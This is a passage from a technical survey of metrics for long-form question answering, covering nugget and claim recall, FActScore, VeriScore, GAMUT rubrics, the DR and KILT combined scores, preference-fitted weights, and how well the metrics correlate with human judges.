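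The scores are less stable than the rankings. In the 2024 evaluation, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, marking 27% of nuggets as fully supported on the 36 questions with edited lists, while the assessors marked 36%. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was more lenient the next year. GPT-4.1 and the assessors matched the same edited nuggets for 20 systems on 22 questions, and every system scored higher with GPT-4.1, with an average of about 0.34 compared with 0.25 from the assessors. A nugget score is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know who or what did the matching.

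The 2025 questions were also longer, so the organisers split each one into subtopics and added a second score, the share of subtopics with at least one fully supported nugget. An answer cannot score well on this measure just by covering one part of the question in great detail.

Nuggets can also be questions with expected answers, much like the disambiguated questions in ASQA. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) automatically generates such question-answer pairs for evaluating longer reports.

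### Checking the candidate's own claims

Claim recall and nugget recall, like Disambig-F1, would not detect the Boston inventor's electric car if Candidate B mentioned it. To catch an invented claim, a program has to start from the claims in the candidate's answer.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, did this for biographies written by language models. A model splits the biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and each fact is then either supported by Wikipedia or not. If $A_y$ is the list of facts in answer $y$, the score is

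$$\text{FActScore}(y) = \frac{\text{facts in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|}$$

Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, scored 71.5%. An automatic version of the check estimated these scores with an error below 2%. Min and colleagues then used it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

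Biographies suit this method because nearly everything in them is checkable. Explanations often contain advice, opinions and analogies, such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". For VeriScore, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had the model extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. The program searches Google for each claim, and a language model decides whether up to ten results support it. With $S$ supported claims out of $|C|$ extracted ones, the score is

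$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

The recall term stops a system from getting a high score by making only one safe claim. $K$ is the median number of claims per answer across all the tested models.

In the running example, the reference sentence contains only two claims, one for each date, although ALCE's procedure calls for three. The program splits Candidate C into about nine claims, depending on how finely it divides the text.

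| | Reference claims it implies | Claim recall | Its own claims that are true | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Candidate B plus the Boston inventor | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Candidate C | 2 of 2 | 1 | 9 of 9 | 1 |

A sensible person would give these verdicts, but a strict entailment model might not credit Candidate B with one of the reference claims, because B never states that the steam carriage was the first of its kind. Neither score penalises Candidate C for the irrelevant sentence about Studebaker, since that sentence is true.

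VeriScore's recall term can treat B unfairly for a different reason. If most of the competing answers were as long as C, $K$ would be 9. B's recall would drop to 2/9 and its $F_1@K$ to 0.36, although it answers the question completely. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object to $K$ because it depends on the behaviour of the models under test. They replace it with a list of facts from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic, and these ratings become weights $w_k$:

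$$\text{Weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{k\,\text{covered}} w_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A version of the test with equal weights compared six models on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 8 claims for every fact on the list and had the highest recall (44.4%) but the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o-mini made about 5 per fact and had nearly the same recall (42.6%) and the highest precision (38.6%).

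Claim precision needs no reference answer, but it needs a good source, because a true claim can look false when the source is missing. In Song and colleagues' validation, three people checked claims against search results. They all agreed on 82% of the 50 claims that all three had labelled, so the task is workable. Across 320 claims, the search results supported 55%, contradicted under 3% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported.

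The same problem may explain why GPT-4o-mini's biographies had a precision of 13.3% in Jafari and colleagues' test, while the older ChatGPT's had 58.3% in FActScore. Both tests covered the same 183 people and used Wikipedia as the source, and GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be that much less accurate. FActScore's human checkers could read Wikipedia freely, but Jafari and colleagues' automatic judge received only the documents that a search had retrieved.

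Precision also takes a lot of computation, because each claim needs its own search and verdict, and a ChatGPT biography contains about 35 facts. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster alternative to this pipeline. VeriScore is still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

### Rubrics

A flat list of facts misrepresents what many questions require. If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names a few, but no particular dish is essential. If someone asks how an object reached its modern form, the steps have to come in the right order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark built for such cases. It has 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. One question is about what a dish is, what its key ingredients are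 and how to prepare it.

Each question gets a rubric, a list of things to check in the answer:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro researches the question on the web and drafts an outline of a complete answer. The outline can contain single facts, lists in which every item is necessary, lists in which a few items are enough, ordered steps, and relationships.
2. It marks each part as critical, valuable or background.
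3. Fixed rules turn the outline into pass-or-fail checks, about 15 per question. A critical list of seven acceptable dishes, for example, becomes one critical check for naming at least two of them and seven valuable checks, one per dish.
4. People revise the checks and the web evidence behind them.
5. An LLM judge gives the candidate one of four verdicts on each check: meets, partially meets, missing or contradicts.

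If $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ are the numbers of these verdicts, in that order, the score for each level of importance is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

The final score weights critical checks at 0.6, valuable ones at 0.3 and background at 0.1. If the two dates about the first American car are the critical checks, Candidate A contradicts both and scores −1 on that level. An answer that admitted ignorance would score 0. An answer that gave 1871 correctly would score 0.5 if it left out 1893 and −0.33 if it gave a wrong second date. Claim recall is 0.5 in both of those cases.

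Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of 14 models, scoring 58.7 on a scale from −100 to 100. Its answers missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest contradiction rate, 2.6%, but missed 39% of the checks and ranked third. A score based only on false claims would not have reflected the difference in missed checks.

To check the grading, Chen and colleagues had two other models regrade every answer. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking as the original grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with scores within 1.8 points. Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher but changed the order of only a few closely matched models. Judges may not always agree this closely. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which grades summaries of research, nugget coverage was the score most sensitive to the choice of judge.

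Neither GAMUT judge favoured its own answers, but all three judges used the same rubrics, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had drafted. If the drafts favoured facts that Gemini tends to mention, changing the judge wouldn't reveal that bias. Human revision should reduce this risk, but the comparison can't show by how much.

The rubrics also take a lot of effort to make and use. General annotators couldn't improve on the model's drafts, so a small in-house team did the work over two rounds. Grading one model then takes about 27,500 verdicts.

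Rubrics still mostly test recall. GAMUT penalises a false statement only if it contradicts something on the list, and naming an eighth dish doesn't change the score, even if the dish doesn't exist. Other rubrics include penalties for specific faults. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, used one with 3,934 criteria for 100 research tasks, and 415 of the criteria subtract points. A judge rates how far each criterion applies, from 0 to 4. These penalties catch only mistakes that the rubric's writers expected, so the Boston inventor probably wouldn't lower the score under either rubric.

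### Who decides what belongs on the list?

The main objection to all the recall methods is that the list of claims may be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that three claims from a reference may not cover every good answer to an open question. Drawing on several documents broadens the list, but its contents still depend on what the search finds.

*Insider Knowledge* (2026) argues that when a language model writes the list of nuggets, a system can reproduce or approximate them. The system might then score well because it resembles that model, whether or not the list describes what people need. To study this, the researchers needed a public test set with nuggets that no model had influenced, and they found only one, from a 2024 TREC pilot.

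One reply is to have people write the list of nuggets and use a model only for the matching. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) points out that the work of matching by hand had limited the use of nuggets. Pradeep and colleagues' results support this approach, since agreement on individual questions rose when people controlled the list. Having people edit a model's draft takes less work but may not be enough. Agreement between the automatic and human rankings of systems was 0.826 on 20 questions with edited drafts, compared with 0.727 on 20 questions where people wrote the nuggets from scratch. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have anchored the editors. With so few questions, the difference could also be due to chance.

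GAMUT addresses this by making the list more flexible. For 86% of its questions, an answer needs only some of the items on at least one list. An answer is therefore not penalized for choosing different valid examples, as long as they are on the list.

A third approach is to look for independent evidence when the list doesn't settle the matter. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) first measured how many correct answers a closed list can miss. On 141 answers to factual questions, exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 that people judged correct and all 26 that they judged wrong.

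Their grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference unless it also contains a serious error. Otherwise it consults a short note of facts that a language model compiled from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia search uses only the question, so the answer can't bias the evidence in its favour. The judge then fills in a fixed form recording whether the answer matches a reference, whether the note supports it and whether it contains a serious error, and a program turns the form into a score.

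Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new answers, 400 of which people labelled by looking up the facts. They measured balanced error, the average of a grader's error rates on correct and wrong answers. FactForm's was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders, an LLM judge that saw only the references. FactForm did better because it rejected fewer correct answers (0.082 against 0.198). However, it accepted more wrong answers (0.073 against 0.027), so it isn't the better choice when accepting a false answer is the more serious mistake.

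The test used questions with short reference answers, so one verdict was enough for each reply. In a paragraph with nine claims, some could be right and others wrong. Grading it this way would probably mean filling in the form for each claim, which would take closer to the amount of work needed to check atomic facts.

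## Ways of combining overlap and correctness

A developer choosing between two systems usually wants one ranking, but overlap and correctness scores may rank the systems differently. Researchers have multiplied the two scores, made one a condition for counting the other, reported them separately, and combined them using weights fitted to human preferences.

### Multiplying the two scores

For ASQA, Stelmakh and colleagues combine the two into the DR (Disambiguation-ROUGE) score, which is their geometric mean:

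$$\text{DR} = \sqrt{\text{Disambig-F1} \times \text{ROUGE-L}}$$

"ASQA: Factoid Questions Meet Long-Form Answers" combines ROUGE-L and Disambig-F1 into a single score, DR, which is their geometric mean. It leaves out STR-EM because STR-EM measures the same thing as Disambig-F1. The geometric mean was chosen because it penalises a system that raises one score by letting the other drop sharply, which an ordinary average does less well. T5 answering from memory scored 33.5 on ROUGE-L and 7.4 on Disambig-F1, which average 20.5, but its DR is 15.7. The harmonic mean, which F1 uses, would be lower still, at 12.1. When the answer is just the question repeated eight times, the ordinary average is nearly 8 and DR is 1.5.

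In the published results, T5 with five passages scored 26.4 and 43.0, and the square root of the product of those scores is 33.7. The trained writers who had the list of facts scored 77.4 and 49.4, which gives 61.8.

The same percentage gain in Disambig-F1 or ROUGE-L raises DR by the same amount. A 10% gain in either score multiplies DR by √1.1, an increase of about 4.9%. T5's DR of 33.7 would rise to 35.3 whether Disambig-F1 went from 26.4 to 29.0 or ROUGE-L went from 43.0 to 47.3.

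Equal gains in points don't count equally. The value of one extra point is roughly DR divided by twice the score that improved:

$$\frac{33.7}{2 \times 26.4} \approx 0.64 \qquad \frac{33.7}{2 \times 43.0} \approx 0.39$$

For T5, a one-point gain in Disambig-F1 raises DR by about 0.64 points, and a one-point gain in ROUGE-L raises it by about 0.39. For the trained writers, the increases are 0.40 and 0.63, because their ROUGE-L is the lower score. A point gained on the lower score always raises DR more.

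These values can show where an improvement came from. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2023), in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, generated 127 million questions from Wikipedia and gave T5 ten relevant ones, with their answers, alongside the usual five passages. DR rose from 33.7 to 35.6. Disambig-F1 rose by 2.5 points, which added about 1.6 to DR, and ROUGE-L rose by 0.8 points, which added about 0.3. Most of the gain therefore came from factual correctness.

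The table shows DR scores for the running example, again with an error-free reader. The last row is a new answer that consists of the first half of the reference: "The first carriage-sized automobile in America was built in 1871."

| | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.905 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference with dates swapped | 0.905 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 0.311 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Candidate C | 0.500 | 1 | 0.71 |
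| First half of the reference | 0.688 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

DR is zero if either score is zero, so Candidate A's familiar wording can't offset its wrong dates. This protection is fragile because a square root rises steeply near zero. If accidental partial credit raised Candidate A's Disambig-F1 to 0.1, its DR would be 0.30.

The last row shows a bigger problem. The half answer, which gives one of the two facts in the expected words, scores higher than Candidate B, which gives both facts in different words.

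### Averaging first or multiplying first

Stelmakh and colleagues' published DR values match, to within rounding, the square root of the product of the dataset's average Disambig-F1 and average ROUGE-L. Calculating DR for each answer and then averaging would give a different number. For Candidates A, B and C, the average Disambig-F1 is 0.667 and the average ROUGE-L is 0.572, so DR is 0.62, whereas the average of their individual DR scores is 0.42.

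Multiplying the averages discards information about which answers had which scores. Suppose two systems each answer two questions:

| | First answer (Disambig-F1, ROUGE-L) | Second answer (Disambig-F1, ROUGE-L) | DR from averages | Average of individual DRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1, 0.9 | 0, 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| System Y | 1, 0.3 | 0, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

System Y's second answer, like Candidate A, is well worded but has no correct facts. The published version of DR gives both systems the same score. A zero for correctness on one answer therefore doesn't cancel that answer's ROUGE-L, which still raises the dataset average.

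The average of per-answer DRs can never be higher than the DR of the averages, so anyone who averages per-answer DRs can get a score that looks worse than the published ones. Averaging first has an advantage, because a per-answer DR would fall to zero if the reader missed both dates in a perfect answer.

### What one number hides

The main objection to DR is that two systems can reach the same score with different strengths. In Amplayo and colleagues' comparison, tuned PaLM led on Disambig-F1 and T5 with five passages led on ROUGE-L, but both had a DR of 32.2.

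Sometimes the order of two systems depends on the decision to weight the scores equally. The single JPR passage has a DR of 28.1, and T5 with one passage has 29.2. JPR scores 22% higher on Disambig-F1, and T5 scores 32% higher on ROUGE-L. A weighted version of the formula would be

$$\text{Disambig-F1}^{\,w} \times \text{ROUGE-L}^{\,1-w}$$

where $w = 0.5$ gives DR. JPR moves ahead of T5 once $w$ exceeds about 0.59. Someone who cares only slightly more about facts than about overlap would choose the other system.

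Answer length also affects DR, because it affects ROUGE-L. Papakostas and Papadopoulou scored raw Wikipedia passages as answers. DR for these works out at 23.4 with one passage, 22.4 with three and 20.5 with five, although Disambig-F1 rises each time. Someone who saw only DR would think that the extra passages contained nothing useful.

The arguments for a single score are mostly practical. A formula fixed in advance stops developers from advertising whichever score favours their system. DR also correlated slightly better with people's overall impressions than Disambig-F1 did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Training a model by trial and error requires a single reward, too. WebGPT, an earlier web-browsing system, used a reward model trained on human comparisons, and Stelmakh and colleagues suggest using DR instead.

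I would accept DR as a way to rank systems that write answers of similar length, as long as its two component scores are reported beside it. Without them, readers can't weight the components differently or see why a score changed.

### Two meanings of "DR"

The components also matter because papers don't always define DR in the same way. In their January 2026 paper on Disco-RAG, Liu and colleagues cite ASQA for the score but expand DR as "Disambiguation Recall". Their appendix defines it as the share of reference answers that the candidate contains:

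$$\text{DR}_i = \frac{\text{reference answers contained in candidate } i}{\text{all reference answers for question } i}$$

This formula includes neither ROUGE-L nor a reader. If the reference answers are ASQA's short answers, it is STR-EM under another name.

The numbers in the paper don't fit that definition. If DR were a containment check, it should be almost identical to exact match, but Disco-RAG with Llama 3.1 8B scores 40.4 on exact match and 32.6 on DR. The row for Tree of Clarifications fits the original formula, since its DR of 36.6 is the geometric mean of its ROUGE-L of 39.7 and the Disambig-F1 of 33.7 from that system's own paper. Liu and colleagues also state that they followed the official evaluation code for each dataset, so the appendix probably describes the score wrongly.

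The Disco-RAG paper doesn't report Disambig-F1, but the original DR formula implies a value of DR² / ROUGE-L. For the 8B model, this implied score rose 70%, from 14.8 with ordinary search to 25.2 with Disco-RAG, while exact match rose only 8%, from 37.3 to 40.4. Either the planned answers were much easier for the reader to interpret, or the DR figures come from some other calculation. Reporting Disambig-F1 would have shown which.

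Even with the right formula, DR changes with any difference in how papers calculate ROUGE-L. T5 with five passages has a DR of 33.7 using the ROUGE-L in the ASQA paper and 32.2 using the lower ROUGE-L in the PaLM comparison. Sun and colleagues copied their baseline scores from the ASQA paper, but they report a DR of 26.9 for the single JPR passage, while the ASQA paper reports 28.1. These differences of 1.5 and 1.2 points are not much smaller than the 1.9-point improvement from Sun and colleagues' own method.

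### Counting overlap only when the source is right

KILT, the benchmark behind the ELI5 leaderboard, uses a condition instead of a product. Petroni and colleagues wanted systems to support their answers with evidence, so an answer keeps its ROUGE-L only if the system also ranked the right Wikipedia page first. Otherwise it scores zero:

$$\text{KILT ROUGE-L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{ROUGE-L}_i \times \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the top page is right}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

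The table gives the ELI5 test results. The last column is the product of the first two, which is what the score would be if finding the right page made no difference to an answer's ROUGE-L.

| System | ROUGE-L | Top page right (%) | KILT ROUGE-L | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no search | 20.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RAG | 14.1 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| BART + DPR | 17.4 | 10.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| System of Krishna and colleagues | 23.2 | 10.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

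Each KILT score is almost exactly the average overlap multiplied by the share of answers that came with the right page, so answers with the right page overlapped with the references about as much as answers with a wrong one. Only about 65 of the 600 test questions count towards each score, so noise could hide a small benefit from having the right page.

The condition doesn't check whether the system used the page. Krishna and colleagues point out that a team could submit the pages from one system and the answers from an unrelated one and still score well. Replacing the retrieved paragraphs with random ones had barely lowered their own system's ROUGE-L, so submitting the answers written from the random paragraphs with the original list of pages would hardly have changed the combined score.

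The condition doesn't check the facts either. A system that found the right page and then wrote Candidate A would keep its 0.905.

Krishna and colleagues also consider the score unfair to models that answer from memory, such as BART, which gets zero because it returns no pages. The score puts systems that combine several pages at a disadvantage too, because it counts only the first page.

The labels marking which pages are correct are also weak. Petroni and colleagues showed crowdworkers four passages per question, chosen from existing search systems' results, and accepted a page if at least two of three workers found enough evidence in it. Agreement between workers on ELI5 was 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Petroni and colleagues kept 600 of the 2,000 test questions they had annotated, and acknowledged that other pages might also contain the answer.

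This kind of condition works better for short answers, which often appear word for word in the right page. When Petroni and colleagues applied it, RAG kept about three quarters of its score (32.7 out of 44.4) on Natural Questions, a dataset of short factual questions, and about an eighth on ELI5.

### Keeping the scores apart

Gao and colleagues report fluency, correctness and citation quality separately, with no combined score, in their ALCE benchmark, which requires models to cite a passage for each statement. They measure correctness by exact match on ASQA and by claim recall on ELI5. They dropped ASQA's reader-based check because they found it "not as stable", so DR can't be calculated from ALCE results.

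For fluency they use MAUVE, which measures how similar a collection of model answers is to a collection of human ones. MAUVE is sensitive to length and style, and became unstable on ELI5 answers of more than 100 words, so they cut the texts to 100 words and treat the score mainly as a sanity check. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, scored 82.6 on ASQA, while GPT-4 scored only 67.1.

An entailment model grades the citations. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages together fully support. A statement without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage can't support the statement alone and the remaining citations can.

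Gao and colleagues tested whether simple tricks could earn undeservedly high scores on the benchmark. One trick was to return the top search result as the answer and cite it, and the other was to return only its first two sentences. The table shows the scores on ASQA, with two kinds of average added for comparison.

| | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
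|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 60.2 | 58.3 |
| Whole top passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 51.8 | 41.7 |
| First two sentences of it | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 61.6 | 50.0 |

Both tricks get nearly perfect citation scores, since a passage always supports itself. The separate columns still show the tricks' weaknesses, because the whole passage scores low on fluency and the two sentences score low on correctness. An ordinary average would rank the two-sentence trick above ChatGPT, but a geometric mean would rank ChatGPT first, which supports using a geometric mean for DR.

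Reporting scores separately can also show a tradeoff that an average would hide. On ELI5, ChatGPT's claim recall was 18.6 when it answered from memory and a program added citations afterwards, compared with 12.0 when it read five passages first. Its citation recall was 15.5 from memory and 51.1 with the passages. Which version is better depends on whether the user needs to check the answer.

ROUGE-L, which Gao and colleagues report in an appendix, would not have shown most of the differences between three versions of ChatGPT on ASQA. The ROUGE-L score was 37.0 with five passages, 36.9 with summaries of ten passages, and 37.1 when ChatGPT answered from memory. Across the same three versions, exact match ranged from 38.2 to 43.3 and citation recall from 26.7 to 73.6.

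Their results also suggest a risk in training a model on an automatic score, because selecting answers by a score made that score too optimistic. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. In a sample of ASQA answers that people also checked, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, but the human score by only 4.6, from 74.7 to 79.3.

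A simpler form of separate reporting is to print the answer length next to DR, as the ASQA paper does. Sun and colleagues also do this, and state that "shorter outputs with higher DR scores are preferred". Their improved system averaged 63.5 words per answer, compared with 71.6 for the original T5 system, so it didn't gain its extra facts by writing more.

### Learning the weights from people

DR weights its two scores equally by design, whereas Jahan and colleagues estimated weights from human choices. Their dataset, LFQA-HP-1M, released in February 2026, contains 1.3 million comparisons in which people preferred one of two long answers to the same question. The team scored every answer in a sample of 5,074 comparisons on nine qualities, none of which involves a reference answer.

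They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear model that predicts a choice between two options. If $x_j$ and $x'_j$ are the scores of the two answers on quality $j$, and $w_j$ is its weight, the model in its simplest form is

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_j w_j (x_j - x'_j)}}$$

The table's last column gives this probability for an answer that scores one point higher on one quality and ties on the rest.

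| Quality | Weight | Chance of winning with a one-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.591 | 64% |
| Completeness | 0.407 | 60% |
| Conciseness | 0.175 | 54% |
| Use of examples | 0.121 | 53% |
| Fluency | 0.092 | 52% |
| Factuality | 0.052 | 51% |
| Specificity | 0.042 | 51% |
| Grammar | −0.038 | 49% |
| Relevance | −0.308 | 42% |

The negative weight on relevance oddly implies that people prefer less relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that the two answers in a pair may score about the same on relevance, or that wordy answers score well on it but lose the comparison. The first explanation fits grammar better than relevance, because grammar's weight is close to zero while relevance's is the third largest in absolute value. Another explanation is that relevance may overlap with coherence and completeness. The same kind of language-model prompt scores all three, and a linear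 model can give one of several closely related inputs a misleading negative weight.

The linear model predicted the human choice 68.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three LLM judges that read both answers did about as well: Gemini 2.5 Flash got 68.3%, Llama 4 Scout 68.4% and GPT-4o 69.4%. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of the nine qualities raised its score to 69.8%. With about 1,400 test pairs, differences of a point or so could easily be chance. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the linear model may not match the best judges of late 2026.

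The linear model also relies on language models, which score six of the nine qualities, including factuality, measured with VeriScore. The linear model adds visible weights, so a developer can see which quality decided a comparison.

Jahan and colleagues then tested the LLM judges for three weaknesses:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after swapping the order of the answers (points) | +0.5 | −1.7 | −2.0 |
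| Share of wrong choices that favoured the longer answer | 59% | 54% | 57% |
| Inconsistent sets of three answers (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) | 4.7% | 12.2% | 15.3% |

Small spelling changes in the answers also cut GPT-4o's accuracy by about a tenth, while swapping in synonyms cut it by less than 3%.

The linear model is described as free of position and length biases. It has no position bias as long as it has no constant term that favours the first answer, because it scores each answer separately and swapping the two only reverses the sign of the difference. Scoring the answers separately also means it can't produce a circular ranking. However, it may still have a length bias, because a language model that scores completeness may itself favour longer answers.

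The weights also depend on whose preferences the model learned from. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a reply counts as preferred over another if it was posted later but received a higher score. Voters on those sites may not notice a false date. If Candidate B scored four points higher than Candidate A on factuality, the largest possible gap on a five-point scale, and tied on everything else, the model would give B only a 55% chance of being preferred.

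## Which scores agree with human judges

Stelmakh and colleagues found that ROUGE-L followed people's overall impressions of ASQA answers with a correlation of 0.82. Xian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 on the same dataset. Both results can be right because they measure different kinds of agreement. The first measures system-level agreement, which is how closely a score, averaged over many questions, ranks whole systems as people do. The second measures answer-level agreement, which is how closely a score ranks individual answers as people do.

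These studies use three correlation coefficients, all of which run from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Pearson's coefficient measures how closely a plot of the metric's scores against people's scores follows a straight line. Spearman's is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's is the share of pairs of items that the metric and people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

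Suppose a person rated the answers about the first American car, giving Candidate B 5 stars, Candidate C 4 and Candidate A 1. ROUGE-L ranks the three in reverse order, so its Spearman and Kendall correlations with the person's ratings are −1, and its Pearson correlation is slightly weaker. An error-free reader's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the person's ratings.

Scores can correlate highly with human scores without matching them. A grader who gave every answer one star fewer than a human judge did would still have a Pearson correlation of 1 with that judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of language models as graders, therefore adds a second test, Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two graders give the same verdict, corrected for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of people in that study averaged 0.80.

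System-level agreement is usually higher because random errors cancel. Suppose a metric's error on one answer is typically three times as large as the real differences in quality between answers. Its answer-level correlation with quality is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3^2}} \approx 0.32$$

Averaging over 100 answers per system cuts the error from 3 to 0.3. If the systems differ in quality as much as the single answers did, the correlation rises to

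$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.3^2}} \approx 0.96$$

Errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel out. If a metric scores long answers too low, a system that writes long answers will have an average that is too low, however many questions the test contains.

### Six sets of answers to ASQA

The ASQA correlations come from blind comparisons and fact counts that Stelmakh and colleagues made for 45 questions. Each question had six answers, four from machines and two from people, grouped into three pairs. The table shows Pearson correlations, multiplied by 100, between these judgments and the automatic scores.

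| What people judged | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required facts found | 72.4 | 99.4 | 97.7 |
| How well the answer explains the ambiguity | 69.0 | 96.4 | 92.7 |
| Fluency | 76.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Overall impression | 81.9 | 92.9 | 95.2 |

These correlations look very strong, but each one rests on only six data points, which can do little to separate one quality from another. For example, the score from a reading-comprehension model that looks for dates and names correlates with fluency at 94.4, even though it doesn't measure fluency, because the better sets of answers were better at nearly everything.

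The two sets of human-written answers also strongly affect the results. Recalculating the last row from the published averages with only the four machine systems gives 39 for ROUGE-L and 89 for both Disambig-F1 and DR. Four points are also weak evidence, but most of ROUGE-L's 81.9 came from scoring human answers above machine answers, which developers rarely need to know.

DR also ranks the three systems that used retrieved passages differently than people did. It puts T5 with five passages first (33.7), then T5 with one passage (29.2), then the single JPR passage (28.1). People put T5 with one passage first (41.1), then JPR (37.8), then T5 with five passages (36.7). Each system took part in 45 comparisons, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie, so the human percentages correspond to 18.5, 17 and 16.5 points. Changing two verdicts could have reversed the order. The study is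 therefore good evidence that DR can separate a weak system from a strong one, but it provides almost no evidence about how well DR ranks systems of similar quality.

### Expert preferences in 2023

Xu and colleagues tested a harder task, predicting which of two answers a person would choose. The answer a metric scored higher counted as its prediction, so random guessing would be right half the time. They compared these predictions with their own experts' choices and with earlier judgments from WebGPT and the ELI5 experiments of Krishna and colleagues. The models that wrote the answers date from 2022 or earlier.

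| | Expert choices (129 pairs) | WebGPT, two model answers (1,923 pairs) | ELI5, human against model (419 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing the longer answer | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Longformer trained on human preferences | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Agreement between people | 0.80 | 0.73 | – |

ROUGE's score of 0.58 covers only 109 pairs, because the history questions had no spare human answer to use as a reference. With so few pairs, guessing would score 0.58 or higher about 6% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that ROUGE did better than guessing. On the ELI5 pairs, ROUGE did worse than guessing because it often scored machine answers above the human answers that people preferred.

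Choosing the longer answer matched human judgments better than ROUGE did in all three columns, but length isn't reliable either. When WebGPT's annotators compared human and model answers for coherence, they chose the shorter one 62% of the time.

A ceiling of 0.80 leaves a lot of room for human disagreement. Economics experts agreed only fairly well (kappa of 0.40), while historians agreed most (0.65). Xu and colleagues read 50 written justifications from experts and 50 from WebGPT's crowdworkers to find out why judges disagreed. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Experts based their choice on completeness twice as often as crowdworkers, who cared more about concise and specific answers. Both groups most often based their choice on which answer was easier to understand, which neither ROUGE nor a reader-based check measures directly.

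The study also included a reader-based score, QAFactEval, which compares what a model extracts from an answer with what it extracts from source documents. When WebGPT's annotators judged which of two answers was more factual, QAFactEval matched their choice 69% of the time, compared with 46% for ROUGE. But when they judged overall quality, QAFactEval matched their choice 50% of the time on one set of pairs and 54% on the other, about the same as guessing.

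### Individual answers from chat models

Xian and colleagues had people rate individual answers from seven chat models for correctness and informativeness, then measured how well each automatic score followed the ratings. Their results table ends with a row labelled "Average", which isn't the average of the rows above it. On ANTIQUE, for example, one column has 83.0 in that row, although the highest entry above it is 74.9. The row is probably the correlation over all seven models' answers pooled, since they describe calculating it across the entire dataset. The table below gives both versions for ASQA, as Spearman correlations multiplied by 100.

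| Score | Reported "Average" | Mean of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Disambig-F1 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 as judge | 32.4 | 26.6 |
| Claude 3.5 as judge | 33.0 | 29.1 |
| Exact match (STR-EM) | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 42.0 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4o with detailed criteria | 55.0 | 54.9 |

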